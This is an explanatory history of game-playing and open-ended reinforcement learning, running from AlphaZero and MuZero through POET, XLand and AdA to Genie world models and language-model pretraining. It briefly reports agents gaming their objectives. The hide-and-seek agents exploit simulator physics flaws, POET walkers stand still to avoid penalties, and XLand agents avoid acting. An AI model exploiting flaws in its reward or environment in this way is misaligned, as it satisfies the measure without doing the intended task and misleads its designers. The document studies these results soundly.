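AlphaGo Zero still had features that suited only Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game, so its designers turned each position into eight training examples. The program was built for games that end in a win or a loss, and its search settings were tuned for Go. It generated training games with its best network so far, which a newer network could replace only by winning 55% of the games between them.

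AlphaZero allowed for draws, did not exploit board symmetry, and updated a single network continuously. It used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that Silver and colleagues scaled the randomness in its exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. People still supplied the rules, a network architecture suited to a grid, and a maximum length for games of chess and shogi.

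The training used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training |
| Result over 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

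AlphaZero overtook two champion programs of the time, Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two, although these times depended heavily on the number of chips used. Someone who played 20 games of chess a day for 60 years would finish about 440,000, or 1% of AlphaZero's total. The Go result makes AlphaZero look slightly better than it should, because its opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for much less time than others.

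Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000, so AlphaZero relied on its network to choose which positions to examine. The programs ran on different hardware, so the matches compared complete systems more than algorithms. A larger evaluation a year later had similar results. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six, Scientific American reported. Its Go training now took 13 days, according to The Next Web (2018).

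AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 most common human chess openings and played each of them frequently during its training. In chess, experience alone was enough to recover much of what people had learned over centuries.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network each for chess, shogi and Go, so the one trained on 44 million games of chess would have had to learn shogi from scratch.

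### What MuZero learns in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places. They determined the position after each imagined move, the moves available there, and whether the game had ended. Most real situations have no such rulebook, so a program that needs one can't plan in them. MuZero replaces it with a learned world model that has three parts:

- One part turns what the agent has observed, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
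- The next takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The last takes a hidden state and predicts the best moves and the value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search runs entirely on hidden states. To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues feed it five consecutive moves from a game MuZero has already played. At each step they compare its predictions with the rewards that followed, the move probabilities the search produced, and the game's eventual result (or, in Atari, an estimate based on the rewards of the next few steps). The hidden state does not have to match the board, or even contain enough information to redraw it. The model can ignore anything that doesn't help to predict rewards, values or good moves, such as the background of a video game.

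MuZero receives the legal moves only for the current position, so its search can include illegal moves further ahead. MuZero soon learns to give these negligible probability because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the model learns to keep predicting the same result.

MuZero plans without being given the rules, but it still needs an environment that enforces them and provides the score. It also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

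MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly beat it at Go, with a smaller network. It also set records across a set of 57 Atari games, where programs that planned with a model had previously done poorly. Its median human-normalized score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for the previous best program, which it beat in 42 of the games.

MuZero's scores took 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years at the console's normal speed. A version that needed less play searched its old games again with its latest network. It reached a median of 731% on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, while the best earlier program reached 431% on the same amount.

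Planning helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. In Go, it kept improving when it had a hundred times longer to search than in training. In Atari, its scores levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and it played well even with one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

### Universe: a thousand environments for one agent

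By 2016 it was clear that one method could learn many games separately. It was harder to build a single agent that learned many things and used them to get better at new ones. OpenAI released Universe for this purpose on 5 December 2016, with more than 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and web tasks such as filling in forms. OpenAI wanted an agent that could "flexibly apply its past experience" to master unfamiliar environments quickly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software*.

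Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be an algorithm that learned across many domains and then handled new problems (*New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer*, 2016). His colleague Greg Brockman expected that an agent would need to learn something general to do well across a rich enough set of tasks. Jack Clark wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI* (2016) that OpenAI's effort on Universe suggested that AI's new "strategic battleground" was environments and computation, and that fixed datasets mattered less.

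An agent in Universe saw the pixels on a screen and sent keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. OpenAI could therefore turn almost any program into an environment without access to its code. But this design removed much of what had made games attractive. Universe ran in real time, at 60 frames a second by default, and the program kept running while the agent chose its next action. Only a few hundred of the environments came with a reward, according to OpenAI's *Universe* documentation.

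Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, liked the project but doubted that it would lead to general AI. Learning by trial and error means making many mistakes, and outside games those mistakes can hurt people. She did not want an agent to learn how to teach by having "a million students not learn fractions".

OpenAI never produced the broadly capable agent it had hoped to train on Universe. It abandoned the platform in favour of *Gym Retro*, a collection of about 1,000 classic video games that runs on emulators and reads the score from the game's memory. In effect it went back to the Atari approach with more games. OpenAI archived Gym Retro in May 2026.

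In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy called the whole period of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep". He had always doubted that games would lead to an AI that could do something like an accountant's work, so at OpenAI he worked on a Universe agent that used web pages, but he said that project came "way too early". An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never completes a web task, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Karpathy thinks it first needs the representations that a language model learns from text.

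OpenAI's later work fits his account. It returned to the idea with a computer-using agent codenamed "World of Bits 2", named after Universe's web tasks. This time the developers started from a pretrained model and applied reinforcement learning only once the model could complete basic tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*.

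### New levels of the same game

Universe required transfer between very different programs. Other researchers at OpenAI tested whether an agent that had mastered some levels of a game could play other levels of the same game, a much easier kind of transfer. An earlier benchmark had tested this with *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but the game has few levels, and agents trained on them struggled with new ones.

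*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that can generate as many levels as a researcher wants. The character starts on the far left, dies if it touches an obstacle, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin on the far right. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one agent with an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each, and then tested them all on new levels. They ran the experiment with a small network of the kind DeepMind had used for Atari and with a larger one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

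| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels was nearly perfect on those but failed on a third of new ones. A larger network needed roughly 4,000 to 8,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on, and a smaller one still did slightly worse on new levels after training on 16,000. The number of levels needed also depended on the task. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

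Cobbe and colleagues found ways to reduce the gap without adding levels. Standard techniques against memorising, such as blotting out random patches of the screen or penalising large parameters, helped. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these.

Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun, extended the test. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents memorised small sets of levels in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen ones. Past a certain point, training scores also rose as the number of levels grew, which is unusual because more examples are normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to an accidental curriculum, in which a large set of random levels includes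 easy ones that prepare the agent for hard ones.

Another experiment imitated the way researchers train agents on Atari. Agents played the levels in a fixed order, moving on when they finished one and starting over when they failed. In most of the games they became competent at the first several levels. When Cobbe and colleagues then shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general. A high Atari score, however far above the human tester's, is therefore weak evidence of a skill that would carry over to other levels, though the result doesn't prove that every Atari agent had memorised its games.

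Both sets of experiments suggest that variety in training made the agents' skills generalize, and they show how much variety the agents needed. Even the agents that closed the gap, such as a network trained on unlimited CoinRun levels, had learned to play only one game properly.

### Closed problems

Silver had worked on every program from AlphaGo to MuZero. In 2025 he and Sutton listed what reinforcement learning had mastered in simulators with a clear reward, including backgammon, poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo. They concluded that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. By simulation they meant closed problems with a single, exactly defined reward, and by reality they meant open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards.

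A chess program has a fixed set of moves, and the rules determine whether it has won, while someone planning a child's education has no list of legal moves, may wait years for a result, and has to weigh exam marks against the child's happiness. They also cannot do tens of millions of practice runs.

Karpathy thinks the agents failed because they started from nothing, while Silver and Sutton stress the kind of problem the agents practised on. The results from Universe can't distinguish between these explanations, because its agents started from nothing and also had few rewards and slow environments.

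Silver and Sutton accept that human data solved the problem of breadth for a time. Language models trained on text could do far more kinds of task than any game-playing agent, and most of the field moved to them. In their view, agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves in this shift, as AlphaZero had done when it found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

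## Generated worlds, and the claim that reward is enough, 2019 to 2026

Skills learned in CoinRun and Procgen carried over to new levels only after practice on thousands of levels, and people had to write a level generator for each game. From 2019 some researchers proposed a more ambitious source of variety, in which the supply of worlds grows as the learner improves. They wanted open-ended processes, which keep producing new and harder challenges, and solutions to them, for as long as they run.

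### Letting an algorithm do the inventing

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) set out the broadest version of this idea. Jeff Clune, then at Uber's AI laboratory, thought that most of machine learning was following what he called the manual approach, in which researchers discover the parts of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually has to assemble them. He listed dozens of candidate parts, such as planning, attention and remedies for forgetting, and nobody knew how many were missing. Assembling the parts looked even harder than finding them, because a part that works well with some others may fail with the rest. The most ambitious combinations at the time used between six and thirteen parts.

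Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of this as possible by itself. It has three parts, which he called pillars:

- a search for good neural network architectures
- meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, so that people no longer design the learning algorithm
- automatic generation of environments to learn in

Clune gave two main reasons to expect this to work. The first was the history of computer vision. Researchers began by programming everything, then let a program learn how to combine features they had designed, and from about 2012 let it learn the entire system, which worked best. The second was evolution, a very simple process that began with the simplest replicators and produced the human mind. He called learning as much as possible the only approach "we are certain can work".

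However, evolution had a planet and billions of years, and Clune accepted that it used an unfathomable amount of computation. Its success shows that such a process is possible, but not how little computation one would need. He thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that his route would probably reach general AI first, and he wanted researchers to pursue both routes. Researchers had worked on the first two pillars for decades but had done very little on generating environments, which he considered the hardest pillar.

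### POET: courses and walkers that grow together

Clune had already helped make a first attempt at the third pillar. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. The agent is a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. It earns reward for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. Five settings define a course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness.

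POET starts with level ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats the following steps.

1. Each walker trains on its own course.
2. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can make new courses by randomly changing that course's settings.
3. POET tries out a copy of the walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the copy scores between 50 and 300. A course on which it scores 30 is too hard for now, and one on which it scores 320 has nothing to teach. Courses that differ most from earlier ones get priority.
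4. From time to time, POET tests the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
5. When there are more than 20 courses, POET retires the oldest.

Moving walkers between courses helped POET find better ways of walking and solve harder courses. In one run, a walker on level ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until, after several hundred rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the level course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. In each run, about half of roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched the exchanges off, POET solved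 none of the courses in the hardest category.

They also tried to reach the same results without POET. Training from scratch on three of POET's courses produced best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counted as success. The walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Another test used a conventional curriculum, which made a course gradually harder until it matched one of POET's. With as much training as POET had used, this often worked for the easiest category of courses but failed on the harder ones.

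This is good evidence that a planned sequence can miss useful detours. But the comparison favours POET, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. POET also produced a collection of specialists, each attached to its own course, and people had chosen the five settings. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), using POET in a new domain would in effect mean redesigning it.

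### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can also supply new challenges, as they do in chess self-play. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used this in a game of hide-and-seek, set in a simulated physical space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Teams of one to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each step, hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so.

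The two sides went through six stages, each one a response to the last.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the far edge of the area |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
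| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked up the ramps. Some of what the agents invented after that came from finding flaws in the simulated physics. An agent could ride a box, for example, because the simulator let it push itself along even when it was not touching the ground, so by standing on a box and holding it, the agent could move both.

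Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents had gained anything beyond the game. They set five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same controls, and compared the hide-and-seek agents with untrained agents and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. On a counting task, they did slightly worse than the agents trained for novelty. They also learned to build a shelter around an object a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although their game had rewarded shelter-building over hundreds of millions of rounds. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately.

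They also wrote that this environment could probably produce no more than six stages. An improving opponent can keep a game challenging only while the game has strategies left to discover. Wang and colleagues had already written, more bluntly, that no amount of practice at beating opponents at Go would produce an AI that writes poetry, so the environment, and eventually the reward, must change too.

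### Reward is enough: the argument

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all at DeepMind, were less concerned about changing the reward.

1. In a rich environment, even a simple goal takes many abilities to pursue well.
2. Behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment will therefore show those abilities.
3. Agents that learn by trial and error can, in practice, become very good at maximising reward there.
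4. So a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence.

The second step follows almost automatically from the first, but the third is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues call it one.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is a measure of cleanliness, perhaps from a person who inspects the kitchen now and then. If the inspector gave a mark out of 10 each evening, a robot that only wiped the counters might average 5. Learning to tell a clean glass from a smeared one might raise the average to 6, and remembering where the utensils are might raise it to 7. A robot that understood conversation could learn that guests were coming and empty the dishwasher in time, which might add another mark. Persuading the children to make less mess might add one more. The robot would acquire perception, memory, language and social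 skill because each raised its mark, even though none was rewarded directly.

Designers could get a particular ability by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for each grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that many different rewards would lead to much the same abilities. An agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects might first learn to recognise pebbles, then learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and found a pebble company.

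If Silver and colleagues are right, Clune's problem of assembling the parts disappears, because abilities that develop in pursuit of one goal already work together. They point to Go, where researchers once studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned only from the results of its games and became good at all three together.

### Can one number express every goal?

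Some researchers think that a single number at each step is too little. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier. They considered three kinds of task, defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

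For example, a driver takes road A one day and road B the next, and must keep to the same side, left or right, on both. The designer can choose any four rewards, one for each side of each road. The totals for the two consistent drivers add up to the same sum as the totals for the two inconsistent ones, because each sum contains all four rewards once. So no choice of rewards gives both consistent drivers higher totals than both inconsistent ones.

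Rewarding the driver for keeping to the same side as yesterday solves this, but that reward depends on the past. Silver and colleagues allow it because, in their definition, the environment supplies the reward and can respond to the agent's whole history. Some of the other counterexamples matter little in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one that requires a reward to rank two policies differently when they differ only in what they would do in a situation neither ever reaches.

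Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to combining several aims in one number. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and had treated methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special cases. But weighting can fail. Suppose the kitchen robot can score 10 for cleanliness and 0 for safety, 0 for cleanliness and 10 for safety, or 4 for both, and its owner wants the compromise. If the two weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided results always scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4, so no choice of weights makes the robot choose what its owner wants.

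A single number can still express this preference if it is the lower of the two scores, which gives the compromise 4 and the other results 0, but someone has to think of that formula. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines classes of goals that cause problems for a single reward, including goals with several objectives and goals that depend on attitudes to risk.

Silver and colleagues can best reply that their argument doesn't require every goal to be expressible as a reward. They distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. Their argument holds if one expressible goal in a rich environment is demanding enough. The mathematical results therefore matter much more for getting an agent to pursue a particular goal than for whether intelligence would emerge.

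### Does the environment do the real work?

The kitchen robot developed each ability because the kitchen made it useful. If the owner lived alone and never spoke, the robot would have no reason to learn language, because understanding it would not increase its reward. AlphaZero, rewarded for winning, became skilled at chess in one environment and at Go in another, and gained no other abilities in either. Since the reward was the same, the difference in skills came from the environment.

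Silver and colleagues accept that the environment shapes which abilities an agent develops, but argue that some form of intelligence will emerge whatever the details, as human brains develop sophisticated abilities in every culture. But every human culture exists in the same physical world, full of other people, and it remains unclear how much simpler an environment could be and still produce general ability. The article also gives no independent measure of how "rich" an environment is. If "rich" only means "demanding many abilities", the first step of the argument is true by definition, and the practical problem becomes how to find or build such an environment, which is Clune's third pillar.

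### How much experience is enough?

"Reward is enough" sets no limit on the experience an agent may need. Silver and colleagues say that they offer no theoretical guarantee about the amount and that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a failed agent needed more practice. In the hide-and-seek experiment, agents took 380 million games to progress from running away to riding boxes.

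They reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward, by predicting what it will observe, estimating the value of situations long before a reward arrives, and watching other agents. They also argue that a fixed dataset, however large, cannot replace the agent's own experience. For example, a record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Neither reply gives an estimate of how much experience general intelligence would take.

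### XLand: one agent for hundreds of thousands of games

Two months after *Reward is enough*, another DeepMind team published an experiment that bears on the conjecture. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the terrain and the games. A task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player, and the other players. The program builds goals from simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something, so a player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or to see an opponent. An agent sees the world from its own position, knows its goal, and gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

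Training had three layers, each on a different timescale:

- Over seconds, reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's network.
- Over hours, a filter chose the tasks. It let an agent play each candidate task ten times and discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard at that point. Several agents trained side by side with different filter settings, and the better ones replaced the worse.
- Over days, the best agent became the teacher of a new generation, which also played against it.

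There were five generations of XLand agents. The first two were rewarded for satisfying the goal and then for undoing it, over and over. These agents can't see their own reward, so with the ordinary reward they learn to avoid touching anything in case they are already succeeding. The last three generations used the ordinary reward.

The final agent had played about 700,000 different games, and Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 held-out tasks without further training. It got some reward on 95% of them. The rest were impossible even for a person, for example because they required an unwilling opponent to hold an object. Getting some reward is a low bar, since a single successful step out of 900 can be enough. As a stricter measure, the researchers compared the agent's score on each task with the best that a mixture of earlier trained agents could achieve. The new agent reached at least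 82% of that score on 90% of the tasks and 112% on the median task. On 42 tasks that people had written by hand, including Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag, it averaged 585 steps of reward out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

The XLand experiments used people only to check which tasks were possible, so the results did not show how the agent compared with a human player.

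The experiment supports the first half of the argument in *Reward is enough*. Training with one very simple form of reward in a varied environment produced an agent that experimented with objects, used simple tools and cooperated with other players. The experiment gives weaker support to the conjecture about learning. With no filtering of tasks and no special early reward, the agents learned nothing useful. In the later generations, removing the filter alone cut performance by about 65%. In a space this large, a beginner learns nothing from most tasks drawn at random, so the designers had to build a system to find the useful ones.

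### AdA: learning a new task from memory

The XLand agent knew the rules of every game it played. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent that could work out hidden rules by trying things. They extended XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come near each other, leaving a purple cube. The player may not know which objects combine, what they produce, or whether a rule leads to a dead end. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks were possible, and the main agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), trained on a pool of 25 billion of them, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

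AdA adapts without any change to its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. During training, it played each task for one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world returned to its starting state after every trial, but AdA kept its memory until a different task began.

The hidden rules stay the same for every trial in a group but change from one group to the next, so results from the first trial help in the second, but memorising a rule in the weights does not help with new groups. The only general way to collect more reward is to try combinations, notice the results and use them in later trials, and reinforcement learning gradually strengthened the weights that made AdA do this. AdA's weights therefore contain a procedure for learning, and its memory contains what it has learned about the current task. This kind of training is meta-learning, Clune's second pillar.

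AdA's memory consists of its recent observations, actions and rewards, and a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, picks out the relevant ones. AdA acted 7.5 times a second and its standard memory covered 1,800 steps, so it could look back four minutes, the length of six of the longest trials. In a task it had not trained on, where the wrong pair of objects disappears, AdA began by testing pairs and sometimes reached a dead end. Once it had found the right pair, it fetched those objects more directly in each later trial.

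Bauer and colleagues trained AdA mostly on tasks where they estimated that its last-trial score was furthest below what was achievable, and this worked much better than choosing tasks at random. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results on new tasks than training on a pool of 200 million, particularly for larger networks. A large network trained from scratch did worse than one about a tenth its size, but not when Bauer and colleagues had it copy the smaller one for the first 4 billion steps.

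They tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks and found that it improved with more trials on over 80% of them. On 30 tasks written by hand, AdA's median score rose with practice at least as steeply as human players' did, especially in the first few trials. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA also needed vastly more experience than people to become able to learn new tasks this quickly. It had spent 100 billion steps in XLand worlds, or about 420 years of play at its normal speed.

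People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. Showing it a demonstration in the first trial helped on many tasks, but could not make up for things its training worlds lacked. AdA could learn new tasks quickly, but only within about the range of variety it had practised on. It also kept nothing after a task ended, so it never built one new skill on another.

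### Worlds that a network draws

XLand's variety still came from a program that people wrote, with three colours and four shapes of object. A learned world model can generate scenes without anyone writing their rules. DeepMind's Genie models learn from large collections of video, then generate an explorable scene frame by frame, with each frame depending on what the player has just done.

DeepMind announced Genie 2, which could turn a single picture into a three-dimensional world, in December 2024. DeepMind said that agents could train in "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds", according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024). Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and generated worlds in real time. Google limited sessions to 60 seconds when it opened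 Genie 3 to some subscribers in early 2026, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* reports. Scenes quickly broke down after about a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*.

Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, doubled the limit to two minutes. It also generates sound, and users can type changes while the scene is running, such as new weather or an extra person, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4*. DeepMind lists training environments for robots and agents among its uses. Details can still drift over longer simulations, and only a small group of testers had access at first, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

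Two minutes is the length of an episode in the first XLand and half of what AdA's standard memory could hold. A Genie 4 world could therefore host a short task or a few short trials, but not the longest groups of trials in AdA's training, which took four minutes. XLand's program tracks whether the purple sphere is near the yellow one, so it can calculate the reward exactly. A Genie scene is closer to a video that responds to the player, so something else has to judge whether the agent has succeeded.

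The worlds are also only as varied and accurate as what the model learned from its videos, so Sutton and Javed's objection to synthetic data applies fairly strongly to them.

*SIMA 2* is the main published test of an agent in these worlds. After training in commercial games and other virtual worlds, the agent could follow instructions in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3. It then improved in those scenes by practising, using only experience it had generated itself. This is further than POET's walkers, the hide-and-seek agents or AdA went, since each of them stayed within a single simulator. But unlike them, SIMA 2 started from human data, so its breadth can't all come from experience.

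It also struggles with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, and its memory is short because looking back further would slow its reactions. Its developers say they hope to move from virtual worlds to physical ones.

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, has gone furthest in using generated worlds to prepare for real ones. Its World Model, announced in February 2026 and built on Genie 3, generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would record in situations its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo argues that rehearsing rare events prepares its cars for complex ones. The announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, so it did not show how much the cars learn from generated scenes.

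## Human text as a shortcut to breadth, 2018 to 2026

POET and XLand generated worlds for agents to practise in. Other researchers got much more breadth without such practice, by training neural networks to predict text that people had already written. By 2020 a single network of this kind could translate, answer questions and write stories. Three years later, after about 420 years of play, AdA could do none of these.

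### Learning by predicting text

Pretraining starts with a huge collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39. If it later gives "Paris" 0.5, the error falls to 0.69. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in this way, according to Patel. A child who heard 30,000 words a day would need about a million years to hear that much.

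Training on human text produces breadth partly because people write about nearly everything they do. Repair manuals contain what mechanics learned from failed engines, and cookbooks contain what cooks learned from failed dishes. A network that learns to predict these books picks up the lessons without repeating the trial and error.

Text is also demanding in the way that "Reward is enough" proposed an environment should be. Predicting the next line of a proof takes different abilities from predicting the next line of a recipe or of a quarrel in a novel, although the training signal is the same.

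Pretraining also provides far more feedback than trial and error, because the model gets a correction at every token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 yes-or-no answers, so each correction can carry much more information than a reward of 0 or 1. Turing wanted a similar channel, separate from reward, for teaching his child machine.

### GPT-3 and Gato

Language models grew quickly. ELMo had about 100 million weights in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, as Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues recount in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020).

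A user could teach GPT-3 a task inside the prompt, without changing its weights. Given a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, it would usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. AdA also learned new tasks using its memory, but only because its training was designed to require it. GPT-3 acquired the ability as a by-product of predicting text, which is full of patterns that a reader can continue after seeing how they start.

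Patel compared how much information a model stores per token during training and in use. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 amount to about 0.07 bits per pretraining token. Each token in a prompt adds about 320 kilobytes to the model's temporary store, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" and compares the prompt to working memory. A model therefore answers questions about a book much better when the prompt includes the relevant chapter.

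DeepMind applied the same method to action. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. The researchers turned words, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into tokens, and trained the network to predict what came next. To play a game, Gato in effect predicted which button a skilled player would press. It could also caption pictures and chat.

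Unlike AlphaZero and MuZero, Gato was general in the sense that one trained system did many kinds of task. But *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023), which builds on Gato's design, points out that in every control task Gato only copied recorded behaviour. It had no way to improve on its recordings by trying something else. It was also unclear whether practice in one domain helped in another. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which introduced a later agent of the same type, reported that its developers knew of no work demonstrating such transfer.

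### Five scopes of experience

Bisk and colleagues, writing in the year GPT-3 was published, doubted that text alone could go much further. They compared trying to learn a language from the internet to trying to learn one from the radio. They argued that words get their meaning from how people use them to communicate, and that much of what speakers rely on is never written down.

They also saw signs of diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, ten times the size of the largest of these, scored 8 points higher but still missed about a quarter of the answers.

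They proposed five "world scopes", each of which adds something to the one before.

| Scope | What the learner has | What it was supposed to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A small, carefully prepared collection of text | Grammar, and which words appear in similar company |
| 2. Internet | Raw text on almost every subject | Broad knowledge, and transfer between language tasks |
| 3. Perception | Pictures, video, sound and touch | Facts that people leave out because everyone can see them |
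| 4. Embodiment | A body, real or simulated, that can act | Cause and effect, learned by intervening |
| 5. Social | Lasting relationships with people | What words do to other people, and why people say them |

"Experience Grounds Language" (2020) uses the example of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with only text may have read that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that has also seen pictures may notice that a baseball is harder, but not how much force it can take. An agent that has handled all three would find that an orange and a baseball have a similar weight and texture, while an orange and a banana both have a peel and are good to eat.

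The fifth scope is about purpose. For example, someone who sees "BULL" painted on a fence has to work out that the writer meant it as a warning and that the bull is on the other side.

Bisk and colleagues set a test for entering each of the last three scopes. A learner is not in the third if it can succeed without perception, not in the fourth if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, and not in the fifth unless it needs a person's cooperation to reach its goals.

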